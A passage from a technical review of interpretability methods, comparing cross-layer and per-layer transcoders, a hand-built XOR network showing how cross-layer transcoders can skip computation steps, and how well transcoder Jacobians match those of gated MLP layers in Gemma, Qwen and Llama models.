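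Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set out the calculation. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that each node's incoming weights add up to 1. If $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of these weights, the strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$$

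adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. Every path into the output starts at a prompt token or an error node, so the influences of these nodes on the output sum to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' share, $\sum_e B_{t,e}$, where $t$ is the output and $e$ runs over the tokens.

For example, suppose the output receives 80% of its input from one feature, and that feature receives 80% of its input from a token. Separate error nodes supply the rest. The score is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Adding another feature that also receives 80% of its input from non-error nodes lowers the score to 0.51. Longer paths therefore have lower scores even if each step is equally accurate.

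In a second pair of example graphs from Ameisen and colleagues, the replacement score is 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with the PLTs. The completeness scores, which average the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, are almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. If every node received this share and every path had the average length given above, the replacement scores would be $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. This check is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that most of the CLT's advantage comes from its shorter paths. The replacement score doesn't depend on whether the model takes the same path, so a CLT with no reconstruction error would score 1 even if it skipped every intermediate step.

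Other groups have also found an advantage for CLTs, though not always a large one. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and collaborators from several organisations, reports that CLTs have higher replacement scores than PLTs on GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters, but that the PLTs are not dramatically worse. It lists as an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that CLTs and PLTs perform very similarly when they replace the MLP layers of an image model.

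Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this risk with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With PLTs, the graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features. The CLT reduces them to features in layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the PLT graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the model works this way too, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

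### A network with two known steps

We can't easily check what the model does with Copenhagen and Denmark. Lange and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, therefore built a small network by hand, so that they knew its steps in advance. Its four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and it computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

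XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the answer is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first MLP layer has four neurons, which detect the differences:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1),\\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1) \end{aligned}$$

The second MLP layer has one neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

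Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so none of them interferes with the others.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer and a pair of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. Both kinds of transcoder reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. The PLT for the second layer reads only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and its features activate only when the answer is true, just as the network's neuron does. But with enough features and sparsity pressure, the CLT has no active features in the second layer.

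In the CLT that Lange and colleagues analyse in detail, eight first-layer features do all the computation, together forming a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write the correct outputs for both layers. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the outputs that should be off.

Take the input $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, for which both XORs are true. In the network, $e$ and $h$ are 1, $f$ and $g$ are 0, and the second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$. The PLTs follow the same route: features in the first layer produce $e$ and $h$, and a feature in the second reads them and produces $i$. In the CLT, a single first-layer feature recognises the whole input. A simplified version of it is

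$$z = \text{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$$

This is 1 at the chosen input and 0 at the other fifteen. One decoder vector writes $e = h = 1$ to the first layer's output, and another writes $i = 1$ to the second layer's output.

The simplified feature also has the right end-to-end derivatives. Near this input, the network computes

$$i = e + h - 1 = (a - b - 1) + (d - c - 1) - 1 = a - b - c + d - 3$$

which is exactly what $z$ computes. The derivatives of $i$ with respect to the four inputs are therefore $(1, -1, -1, 1)$ in both cases. The difference only appears when we look at the second layer separately. In the network, raising $e$ by 0.1 in the second layer's input raises $i$ by 0.1. In the CLT it has no effect, because no active feature reads $e$. An attribution graph from this CLT would show the answer coming directly from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with no contribution from the two XORs.

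### The cost of an extra decoder

Lange and colleagues argue that the training loss encourages such shortcuts. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature with activation $a_i$ adds

$$\lambda \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_i\|\,a_i\right)$$

to the sparsity penalty. Here $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants, and $W_i$ is the single long vector that results from joining all the feature's decoder vectors end to end. Suppose a feature writes to $N$ layers with decoder vectors of length $r$. By Pythagoras, the joined vector has length

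$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \cdots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N}$$

If $N$ separate features did the same job, each with one decoder vector of length $r$, their lengths would add up to $rN$. With nine layers, that total is $9r$, compared with $3r$ for the single feature.

The tanh function increases the difference because it levels off at 1. If $c\,r\,a_i = 1$, the penalty in units of $\lambda$ is $9\tanh(1) \approx 6.85$ for the nine features and $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$ for the single feature. Giving an active feature a second decoder vector raises its penalty from 0.76 to 0.89, whereas activating a new feature adds another 0.76.

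CLTs that keep only the features with the highest scores have no such penalty, so nothing discourages extra decoder vectors. Zhuo and colleagues score each feature by multiplying its activation by the length of its joined decoder vector, then keep the 360 highest scores across all layers. Writing to more layers therefore raises a feature's rank.

A small penalty for extra decoder vectors is desirable when the model computes one concept over several layers. But the penalty is just as small when a feature skips a computation that takes the model several layers.

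The number of features in a transcoder limits which steps it can skip, because computing something in one step often takes many more units than computing it in two. Suppose we extend the XOR network to $k$ pairs of inputs, all of which must differ. The network then needs $2k + 1$ neurons, but a one-step version needs a feature for each of the $2^k$ inputs with a true answer. With ten pairs, that means 21 neurons or 1,024 features. Large CLTs have millions of features, though, and only one of these 1,024 is active at a time. The inactive features add nothing to the sparsity penalty.

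The XOR experiment shows that CLT training can find the shortcut, but it doesn't fully confirm this explanation of why. Averaged over the 16 inputs, 1.25 of the network's five neurons are active, while the CLT analysed in detail has about two active features, so a direct copy of the neurons would have been sparser. Lange and colleagues standardised the outputs before training, which may matter because standardising turns a neuron's zero output into a nonzero value, and the transcoder may need an active feature to produce it.

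### Features and attributions by layer

If the argument holds for language models, CLTs trained on them should rely heavily on features in early layers. To test this, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 of them active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in the PLTs the number was similar across layers. They trained the PLTs jointly, summing the loss over layers as they did for the CLT, so separate training can't explain the difference.

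Other CLTs have a different pattern. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe a project in which one team found that the number of active features generally increased with depth, then fell sharply in the last few layers. The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base has an average of 10 active features per layer. The number peaks at 14.4 in layer 16 and falls to 0.9 in the last layer.

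The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, which explains the peak. But the early layers have more active features than their low error would suggest, with 13.8 in layer 3. Zhuo and colleagues say this is because early features can write to all later layers, as Lange and colleagues would predict. They give the same reason for why the last layers need few features of their own. This pattern supports the idea that early features take over work from later ones, but the extreme concentration in the first layer of GPT-2 may not be typical.

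Counting active features also doesn't show which of them matter for a particular output. Lange and colleagues therefore ran 60 prompts through two existing replacement models of Gemma 2 2B, one with a CLT and one with PLTs. For each layer, they calculated what share of the positive contributions to the most likely next token came from features in that layer or earlier ones. With PLTs, this share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the CLT, nearly all the positive contributions came from features in the first two layers.

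We would expect even a faithful CLT to show some of this difference. If a model computes a concept in its first layer and strengthens it in the next ten, a CLT can represent all of this with one early feature, and the whole contribution then counts as early. The two sets of transcoders also came from different research groups, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

### Two explanations of a software licence

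The choice of transcoder can change what a researcher concludes about a model. The MIT licence, a standard text included with much software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Lange and colleagues asked how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" from the words before it. The model might recall a memorised sequence, use its general knowledge of grammar and licences, or do both.

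The PLT graph suggests that the model uses its general knowledge of language and adds a small memorised correction. One group of late features promotes all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". These features receive input from features for "and/or" and for software licences. They also have some direct connections from words in the licence, which may reflect memorisation. Another group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, including "edit", "build" and "install". Together, the two groups make "sell" almost certain.

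The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features. It contains a feature that promotes "sell" and another that activates on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify individual words or activate on nearly all text. A researcher with only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the licence and looked up the next word.

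The verb-list features seem to correspond to something general in the model. Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without, and the features activated at the expected place in 11 of the first group and none of the second. When they pushed the model's activations against these features, it predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on a licence they had made up shifted the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "printing", an effect that memorisation of the MIT licence can't explain.

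It is harder to say how much the features contribute to the original prediction. A model might represent the grammatical form of a verb and still rely mostly on memory for a text it has seen many times. One reader commented that the case could simply mean that this CLT had missed a feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the loss encourages exactly this failure in the middle layers, but a single case can't show how common it is.

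### Which transcoder is wrong?

When a CLT and a PLT give different accounts of a language model, either could be wrong. Lange and colleagues accept that Gemma may use a shallow lookup for the licence, in which case the CLT would be right and the PLTs would show intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't take. PLTs can't be assumed correct, since Olah's absolute-value example shows that a transcoder for a single layer can also be unfaithful. PLTs may also make a computation look longer than it is, by splitting a concept that several layers compute together into a series of features that seem to cause one another.

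The XOR network has a known answer, but it is unusually favourable to shortcuts because a lookup table can cover all 16 inputs. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be impossible when there are far more inputs, which would force a CLT to reuse intermediate results. For example, in the extended network with $k$ pairs, the one-step version would need about a trillion features when $k = 40$. A language model's training text may still contain a few very common combinations, such as the wording of a licence, for which a lookup table is small enough.

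One reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested running the XOR network and the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues thought the test was worthwhile but didn't accept it as a definition of faithfulness.

We can work out the result for the simplified features. There are four of them, one for each input with a true answer:

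$$\text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a - b) \pm (c - d) - 3\big)$$

When all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, neither difference can exceed 2 in size, and the sum of these features equals $i$ exactly, so the suggested test would find no disagreement. Outside this range, the sum can differ from $i$. At $(2, -1, 1, 1)$, the network computes $e = 2$ and then $i = 1$, but all four features are zero because $a - b$ is 3 and $c - d$ is 0. A second-layer feature that copied the network's neuron would still give the right answer. The trained CLT has different weights, so it may be wrong at other inputs, including some between −1 and 1.

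### Cutting the connection between layers

Lange and colleagues propose testing whether a CLT has skipped a step by stopping a later layer from reading what an earlier layer wrote, while leaving the earlier layer's own contribution in place. The behaviour should survive if the two layers compute the same concept in parallel, but break if the later layer depends on the earlier layer's result.

Suppose two layers each read the word "Copenhagen" from the prompt and each add 0.5 to the same direction in the residual stream. Hiding the earlier layer's contribution from the later one leaves the total at 1. In the XOR network at $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, hiding $e$ from the second layer changes $i$ from 1 to 0. The CLT would predict no change in either case, so the test shows it is right about the first network and wrong about the second.

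Deleting a neuron is less informative because the output falls whether the layers work side by side or in sequence. Deletion would lower the total from 1 to 0.5 in the Copenhagen example and lower $i$ from 1 to 0 in the XOR network.

The test is harder to interpret when a layer reads the Copenhagen direction that an earlier layer wrote and adds more of it. Cutting the connection then weakens the concept, although the later layer computes nothing new. Handling this kind of repetition is one of the main reasons for using CLTs. Lange and colleagues suggest also comparing the directions that the layers write. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the earlier layer has computed a separate intermediate result. By this standard, a CLT can reasonably merge layers that strengthen "Copenhagen", but it should probably keep the step from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark".

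The cut is easy to make in the XOR network, where every quantity has its own direction. In a language model, the directions of different concepts overlap, so hiding one from a layer would probably disturb others. Lange and colleagues ran the test only on the XOR network.

As an easier check for warning signs, Lange and colleagues recommend comparing the number of active features in each layer of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with the number in per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for the same model. A layer with clearly active neurons but no active CLT features is especially suspicious.

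### Changing the penalty

Lange and colleagues consider the most promising remedy to be adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector. A feature that writes to $N$ layers with vectors of length $r$ would then count as $rN$, the same as $N$ separate features. They had not trained a CLT this way when they proposed it.

Jakob Hansen tried the change on CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers. The lengths of the decoder vectors varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh. He suggests that a separate penalty on the decoder vectors might help.

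The tanh may explain why the change had so little effect. In the earlier nine-layer example, the penalty on the joined vector is $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$. Adding the lengths separately raises this shortcut's penalty by only about half a percent, to $\tanh(9)$, which is almost exactly 1. Nine separate features still have a total penalty of 6.85. Applying tanh to each layer's decoder length before adding would make the shortcut's penalty equal to that of the nine features. Hansen also measured only the spread of active features, so the trial doesn't show whether the CLTs skipped fewer steps.

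Another proposal is to penalise large differences in the number of active features between layers. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a CLT with exactly 10 active features in every layer, which gives some idea of how much such a penalty might reduce performance. It did modestly worse than the CLT that could distribute the same total freely, with a normalised error of 27.6% against 27.1% and a replacement score of 0.58 against 0.62. But equal numbers don't guarantee that the later features perform the model's later steps, and Lange and colleagues warn that forcing features into a layer that does little computation could produce spurious ones.

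Researchers could instead limit how far a feature can write, for example to the next five layers. CLTs would then take much less compute to train. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs 3,240 sets of decoder vectors, one for each pair of layers, whereas the limited version needs only about 400. The limit would also rule out the longest shortcuts, such as a first-layer feature that writes directly to the last layer. But shorter ones would remain possible, including the one in the XOR network, which spans only two layers.

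None of these changes gives the CLT any information about the model's intermediate steps beyond the layer outputs it already has to match. Lange and colleagues therefore also suggest rewarding features whose activations correlate with those of real neurons in the same layer. This would tie the features more closely to the model's computation, but it might penalise a faithful feature that represents a combination of many neurons.

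## How closely do transcoders match the Jacobians of language models?

Small networks with known parts show that a transcoder can use the wrong mechanism, but not how much this happens in language models, whose mechanisms nobody knows in advance. We can still compute the Jacobian of each MLP layer and compare it with the transcoder's. For a transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is about 0.3. Sparsity alone would keep this number well below 1, so a low value doesn't by itself show that the transcoder is unfaithful.

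### Computing the alignment

The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models all use gated MLP layers. A neuron in a gated layer has two input weight vectors, $w_g$ and $w_u$, and its activation is a product:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_g \cdot x, \quad u = w_u \cdot x$$

The nonlinearity $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU, close to $g$ for large positive $g$ and close to zero for large negative $g$. By the product rule, the gradient of the activation is

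$$\nabla a = \sigma'(g)\,u\,w_g + \sigma(g)\,w_u$$

If $d_i$ holds the output weights of neuron $i$, the layer's Jacobian is a sum of outer products over all the neurons. The transcoder's Jacobian is a similar sum over its active features, with encoder vectors $e_f$ and decoder vectors $d_f$:

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i d_i\,(\nabla a_i)^\top, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{f\text{ active}} d_f\,e_f^\top$$

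Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity of these two matrices, each flattened into a vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski averaged it over 64 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, leaving out the first three tokens of each passage.

Gemma 3 normalises the output of each MLP layer and rescales every coordinate by a learned weight. In many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features point along these weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians before the rescaling because these few units dominated the cosine similarity when it was included.

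If we multiply the transcoder's Jacobian by the constant that best fits it to the layer's, an alignment of $c$ leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian unexplained. At an alignment of 0.3, the transcoder explains 9% of it. The same fraction applies to the layer's average squared response to small input changes in uniformly random directions. Earlier parts of the model don't write to most of these directions, so the alignment can be low even if the transcoder responds well to the changes those parts do make.

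### The limit from sparsity

A transcoder with $r$ active features has a Jacobian of rank at most $r$. How much this lowers the alignment depends on the singular values of the layer's Jacobian, which measure how much it stretches each of a particular set of perpendicular input directions. The squares of these values sum to the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm.

Let $J$ be the layer's Jacobian, with singular values $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$, and let $K$ be any matrix of rank at most $r$. The outputs of $K$ lie in a space of at most $r$ dimensions. Let $P$ be the projection onto that space. The part of $J$ outside the space contributes nothing to $\langle J, K \rangle$, the dot product of the two flattened matrices, so

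$$\langle J, K \rangle = \langle PJ, K \rangle \leq \|PJ\|_F\,\|K\|_F$$

No projection onto $r$ dimensions can keep more of $J$ than its $r$ largest singular values, so $\|PJ\|_F^2 \leq s_1^2 + \dots + s_r^2$. Dividing by the norms of $J$ and $K$ gives the ceiling:

$$\cos(J, K) \leq \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + \dots + s_r^2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots}}$$

With 1,000 equal singular values and 50 active features, the ceiling is $\sqrt{50/1000} \approx 0.22$. Reaching 0.9 would take 810 active features. The ceiling is much higher when a few directions dominate. If the $i$-th singular value is proportional to $1/\sqrt{i}$, 50 features can reach 0.78, and if it is proportional to $1/i$, they can reach 0.99.

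The transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B has about 47 active features per token, and the model's vectors have 2,560 dimensions. If all 2,560 singular values of the layer's Jacobian were equal, the transcoder's alignment with it could be at most 0.14. The measured alignment is 0.3, so the layer must respond more strongly in some directions than in others.

Even this ceiling overstates how well a transcoder can match the Jacobian, because the best low-rank matrix can use different directions for each token. A transcoder is limited to a fixed set of encoder and decoder vectors, and the same features must also produce the right outputs.

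### Linear maps in place of features

If rank is the obstacle, one solution is to give each active unit a higher rank. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

Like a transcoder feature, each unit $t$ has a vector $e_t$ and a threshold $b_t$ that determine when it is active. An active unit applies a matrix, $U_t V_t$, to the input instead of adding a fixed decoder vector to the output. Because $U_t$ is narrow, the matrix has limited rank and needs far fewer parameters than a full one.

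In the best MOLT runs, for every transform of rank 512 there were two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. Those 31 transforms have about as many parameters as 2,600 transcoder features. For each active transform, the MOLT's Jacobian contains the transform's matrix plus a rank-one term for the change in the transform's activation. This term doesn't raise the maximum rank, because the transform can already produce the term's output direction. Two active transforms of ranks 512 and 32 can therefore produce a Jacobian of rank up to 544, compared with at most 2 for two active transcoder features.

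Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders and MOLTs with equal numbers of parameters on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the same L0, the MOLTs had much lower reconstruction error. Even the smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, the largest of which had about 10 million features. The researchers measured Jacobian alignment on a different model, the 18-layer network that Ameisen and colleagues used for circuit tracing, and the MOLTs again scored substantially higher at equal L0.

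Comparing MOLTs and transcoders at equal L0 favours MOLTs, because an active transform may contain hundreds of directions, so equal L0 doesn't mean equally simple explanations. Lindsey and colleagues point out that MOLTs' higher alignment is expected given the rank limit on transcoders. It therefore doesn't show that transcoders make poor use of the rank they have.

The transcoders' Jacobian alignment also appeared to fall as the dictionaries grew, while the MOLTs' alignment was more stable. This is harder to explain by rank, because the rank limit depends on the number of active features rather than the size of the dictionary. At a fixed L0, a larger dictionary should be able to match the Jacobian at least as well. Larger transcoders for Haiku did have lower reconstruction error, although the improvement seemed to level off. If the two models behave alike, extra features improve the match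 to the outputs but worsen the match to the Jacobian.

Narrower features could have this effect. Lindsey and colleagues observe that transcoders break addition into a lookup table, with separate features for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". An extreme lookup table would approximate $y = x$ between 0 and 1 with a staircase. Its normalised error would be 1% with ten steps and 0.01% with a hundred, but its slope would be zero on every step. Transcoder features aren't usually this flat, and nobody has shown that narrower features are why the alignment falls.

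Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar replacement called a mixture of decoders. It keeps a hidden layer as wide as the original's, in which all units can be active, and makes the maps from that layer to the output sparse. If $D$ is a shared decoder matrix, map $n$ has the weights

$$W_n = D\,\text{diag}(c_n)$$

so it rescales each output coordinate by an entry of its own vector $c_n$. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal doesn't change the rank, so every map has the full rank of $D$ but adds only one vector of parameters. Across 108 replacement layers in four language models, the method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders. Oldfield and colleagues treat accurate reconstruction as some evidence of faithfulness, but it is evidence about values.

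Both methods are harder to interpret than a transcoder. A person can list the tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes, but a matrix of rank 512 has no single output direction. Lindsey and colleagues could usually tell when a transform was active, such as on full stops or Spanish text, but they found it harder to say what the transform did. In one attribution graph, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which added little to what the two features already explained.

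### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski used ordinary transcoders and asked which features account for the alignment. They studied 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

To compare features with gated neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski first needed a single input direction for each neuron. When a neuron is strongly active, $g$ is usually positive and $u$ can have either sign, so the gradient is roughly $u\,w_g + g\,w_u$. If $g$ and $u$ are similar in size, the gradient points along $w_u + w_g$ for positive activations and along $w_u - w_g$ for negative ones, up to sign. They therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation.

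A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a high cosine similarity to those of the same neuron. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Such matches don't happen by chance, since a random vector's best match among the 20,480 input directions in a Gemma 3 4B layer would have a similarity of roughly 0.08.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are often active. In the transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they make up 8.9% of the features and 63.8% of all activations. At the same relative depth in the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features are less common in early layers, and their share varies between transcoders. With the stricter threshold, their average share of activations over the second half of the layers ranges from 14% for Qwen 3 1.7B to 59% for one of the Gemma 3 4B transcoders.

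Shabalin and Piotrowski then split the transcoder's Jacobian at layer 22 into two sums, one over the neuron features and one over the other features. The neuron features alone had an alignment of about 0.3, as high as the full transcoder's, while the other features together reached about 0.05. Results were similar for all six Gemma 3 transcoders they tested, which covered three model sizes. In late layers, the neuron features matched the full transcoder's alignment almost exactly. Over most layers, the other features scored around 0.1.

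We would expect neuron features to align with the Jacobian, partly because of how they are defined. The similarity between two outer products is the product of the similarities of their vectors, so a neuron feature that meets the 0.7 threshold has a similarity of at least 0.49 to the matrix formed from its neuron's input direction and output weights. When the neuron is strongly active, that matrix is close to one of the terms in the layer's Jacobian.

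The low score of the other features is more informative because they are numerous enough to have contributed more. They supply at least a third of the activations, about 17 of the 47 on an average token. Their alignment of 0.05 is over a hundred times what random vectors would give, but it accounts for only 0.25% of the Jacobian's squared norm.

### What lowers the alignment?

An alignment of 0.3 could come from the rank limit, from superposition in the layer or from an unfaithful transcoder. To test the first explanation, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder with the layer's own neurons under the same rank limit. On each token, they computed the Jacobian from only the neurons with the largest activations, keeping as many neurons as the transcoder had active features.

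In late layers, the neurons' alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's, and it reached most of the ceiling computed from the singular values. The rank limit thus explains much of the gap between the transcoder's alignment of 0.3 and a perfect 1, but not why the transcoder does worse than an equal number of neurons. If the neurons' alignment is also 0.1 to 0.2 higher at layer 22, they account for 16% to 25% of the squared Jacobian there, and the transcoder accounts for 9%.

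Some of this gap may have nothing to do with mechanism. A gated neuron's gradient turns as $g$ and $u$ change, while a feature's encoder vector is fixed. Suppose $w_g$ and $w_u$ are perpendicular and equally long, and a feature reads exactly along $w_g + w_u$. The cosine between its encoder vector and the neuron's gradient is

$$\frac{g + u}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{g^2 + u^2}}$$

This is 1 when $g = u$ and 0.89 when one is three times the other. The selected neurons have the correct gradient on every token, so they have an advantage over even the best possible copy with fixed vectors.

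Gated layers also weaken the link between sparse activations and a sparse Jacobian. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero usually has zero slope too. A gated neuron with $g = 4$ and $u = 0$ also outputs zero, but its gradient is about $4w_u$, so raising $u$ to 0.1 raises the activation to about 0.4. A transcoder that leaves out this neuron loses no output accuracy at that input but misses a large derivative. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected neurons by activation, so their selection can also leave out neurons with large derivatives.

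A better comparison changes only how the transcoder starts training. Shabalin and Piotrowski set each encoder vector to a random neuron's input direction plus a little noise, which they call neuron initialisation, then trained as usual. These transcoders reached the same loss as ordinary ones, and faster. At layer 22, the share of features whose encoder vector had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The average Jacobian alignment was also higher. Since the architecture, the loss and the number of active features were the same, the ordinary transcoder could have been better aligned, but training it to match output values did not lead to that solution.

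Superposition is harder to rule out. Olah expects it to "blur" the Jacobian. If a concept uses ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian contains responses to those things too, and a transcoder that describes only the active concept will omit those responses.

Take ten active neurons with perpendicular input weights $e_1, \dots, e_{10}$ and perpendicular output weights $d_1, \dots, d_{10}$, all of length 1. Their Jacobian is $\sum_i d_i e_i^\top$. Suppose the concept lies along $v = (e_1 + \dots + e_{10})/\sqrt{10}$. A single feature can reproduce the response to $v$ exactly:

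$$F = \frac{d_1 + \dots + d_{10}}{\sqrt{10}}\left(\frac{e_1 + \dots + e_{10}}{\sqrt{10}}\right)^{\!\top}$$

$F$ has an alignment of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ with the ten neurons' Jacobian. A feature that copies the first neuron, $d_1 e_1^\top$, has the same alignment but produces a tenth of the squared response to the concept. We can't tell from the alignment which feature is more useful, and $F$ wouldn't count as a neuron feature because its similarity to each neuron is 0.32.

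Shabalin and Piotrowski found some features of this kind. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond, but none is specific to the colour. One also responds to "transparent". One of their own transcoders has a feature that responds most strongly to the word "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors has a similarity of 0.85 to the feature's decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron. A feature like this may describe the computation better than any single neuron does.

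Superposition doesn't fully explain the result, though. In the ten-neuron example, the combined feature and the copied neuron are equally aligned, while in Gemma the non-neuron features are much less aligned. This could be because they represent concepts that activate many neurons weakly, since weakly active gated neurons tend to have smaller gradients, or because they correspond to nothing in the layer.

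Other evidence suggests that superposition in MLP neurons may be limited. Shone and Dunlap rarely found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress concepts in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, and that compressing them in the neurons too would create too much interference. If so, less of the missing alignment would be an artefact of superposition.

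The sparse layer that Korznikov and colleagues copied avoids both complications, because the transcoder could use as many features as the layer had active neurons, and the neurons gave the correct decomposition. Even so, the average similarity between the transcoder's vectors and the neurons' was only 0.56 for inputs and 0.71 for outputs. If the matching vectors belonged to the same features, the outer products would have a similarity of roughly 0.4. This is the clearest sign that ordinary training can learn the wrong decomposition when a better one is available, although it comes from a very small model.

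The number of active units probably still restricts transcoders seriously in large models. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons, or about 4,600 per layer, to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The transcoders for that model have around 41 active features. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one feature can stand for several neurons and inneratom-ai didn't retrain the model after removing neurons. But a transcoder with 41 active features is likely to omit many small effects.

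### Features that change from run to run

If a feature corresponds to something in the layer, we might expect a second training run to find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights within each pair. Each transcoder kept the 64 largest activations on each token. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors, with a similarity above 0.7 for both.

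| Features in the transcoder | Shared between runs | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

More than 90% of the neuron features in the smallest and largest transcoders appeared in both runs. Making the transcoder 30 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features. When the transcoder had a million features, about 2% were shared, and these accounted for 13.7% of the activations.

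Many of the other features had barely moved during training. In a transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of non-neuron features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, while the median for neuron features was close to zero. A feature that stays this close to its starting value can still lower the reconstruction error, because training can adjust its decoder vector. But its encoder direction is largely random, so it is weak evidence of what the layer responds to.

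The pattern depends on the type of transcoder. A JumpReLU transcoder of the same width had 67,000 shared features, at most 13,000 of them neuron features. Most of its non-neuron features also moved well away from their starting values, apart from those that never activated. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what these stable features represent.

The Gemma 3 transcoders behind the alignment results use JumpReLU, so random starting weights may explain little of their low alignment. But stability across runs doesn't show that a feature is faithful. Two transcoders trained on the same text with the same sparsity penalty could both learn a datapoint feature like the one in Olah's example, because in both runs the same input would repeat and the feature would reduce the number of active features.

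### Better predictions with worse reconstruction

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that reconstruction error is a poor guide to how well a replacement preserves the model's predictions. They measured predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original model's next-token probabilities $p_i$ with the replacement model's probabilities $q_i$:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

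The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the replacement gives them 0.8 and 0.2, it is about 0.04.

They built a replacement model from neurons by keeping only the most active ones in each layer. At first it performed badly. On Gemma 3 4B the normalised reconstruction error was above 1, worse than always outputting the layer's average, probably because of the normalisation after each MLP layer. They then added a trained linear map that corrects the pruned layer's output $y$:

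$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$$

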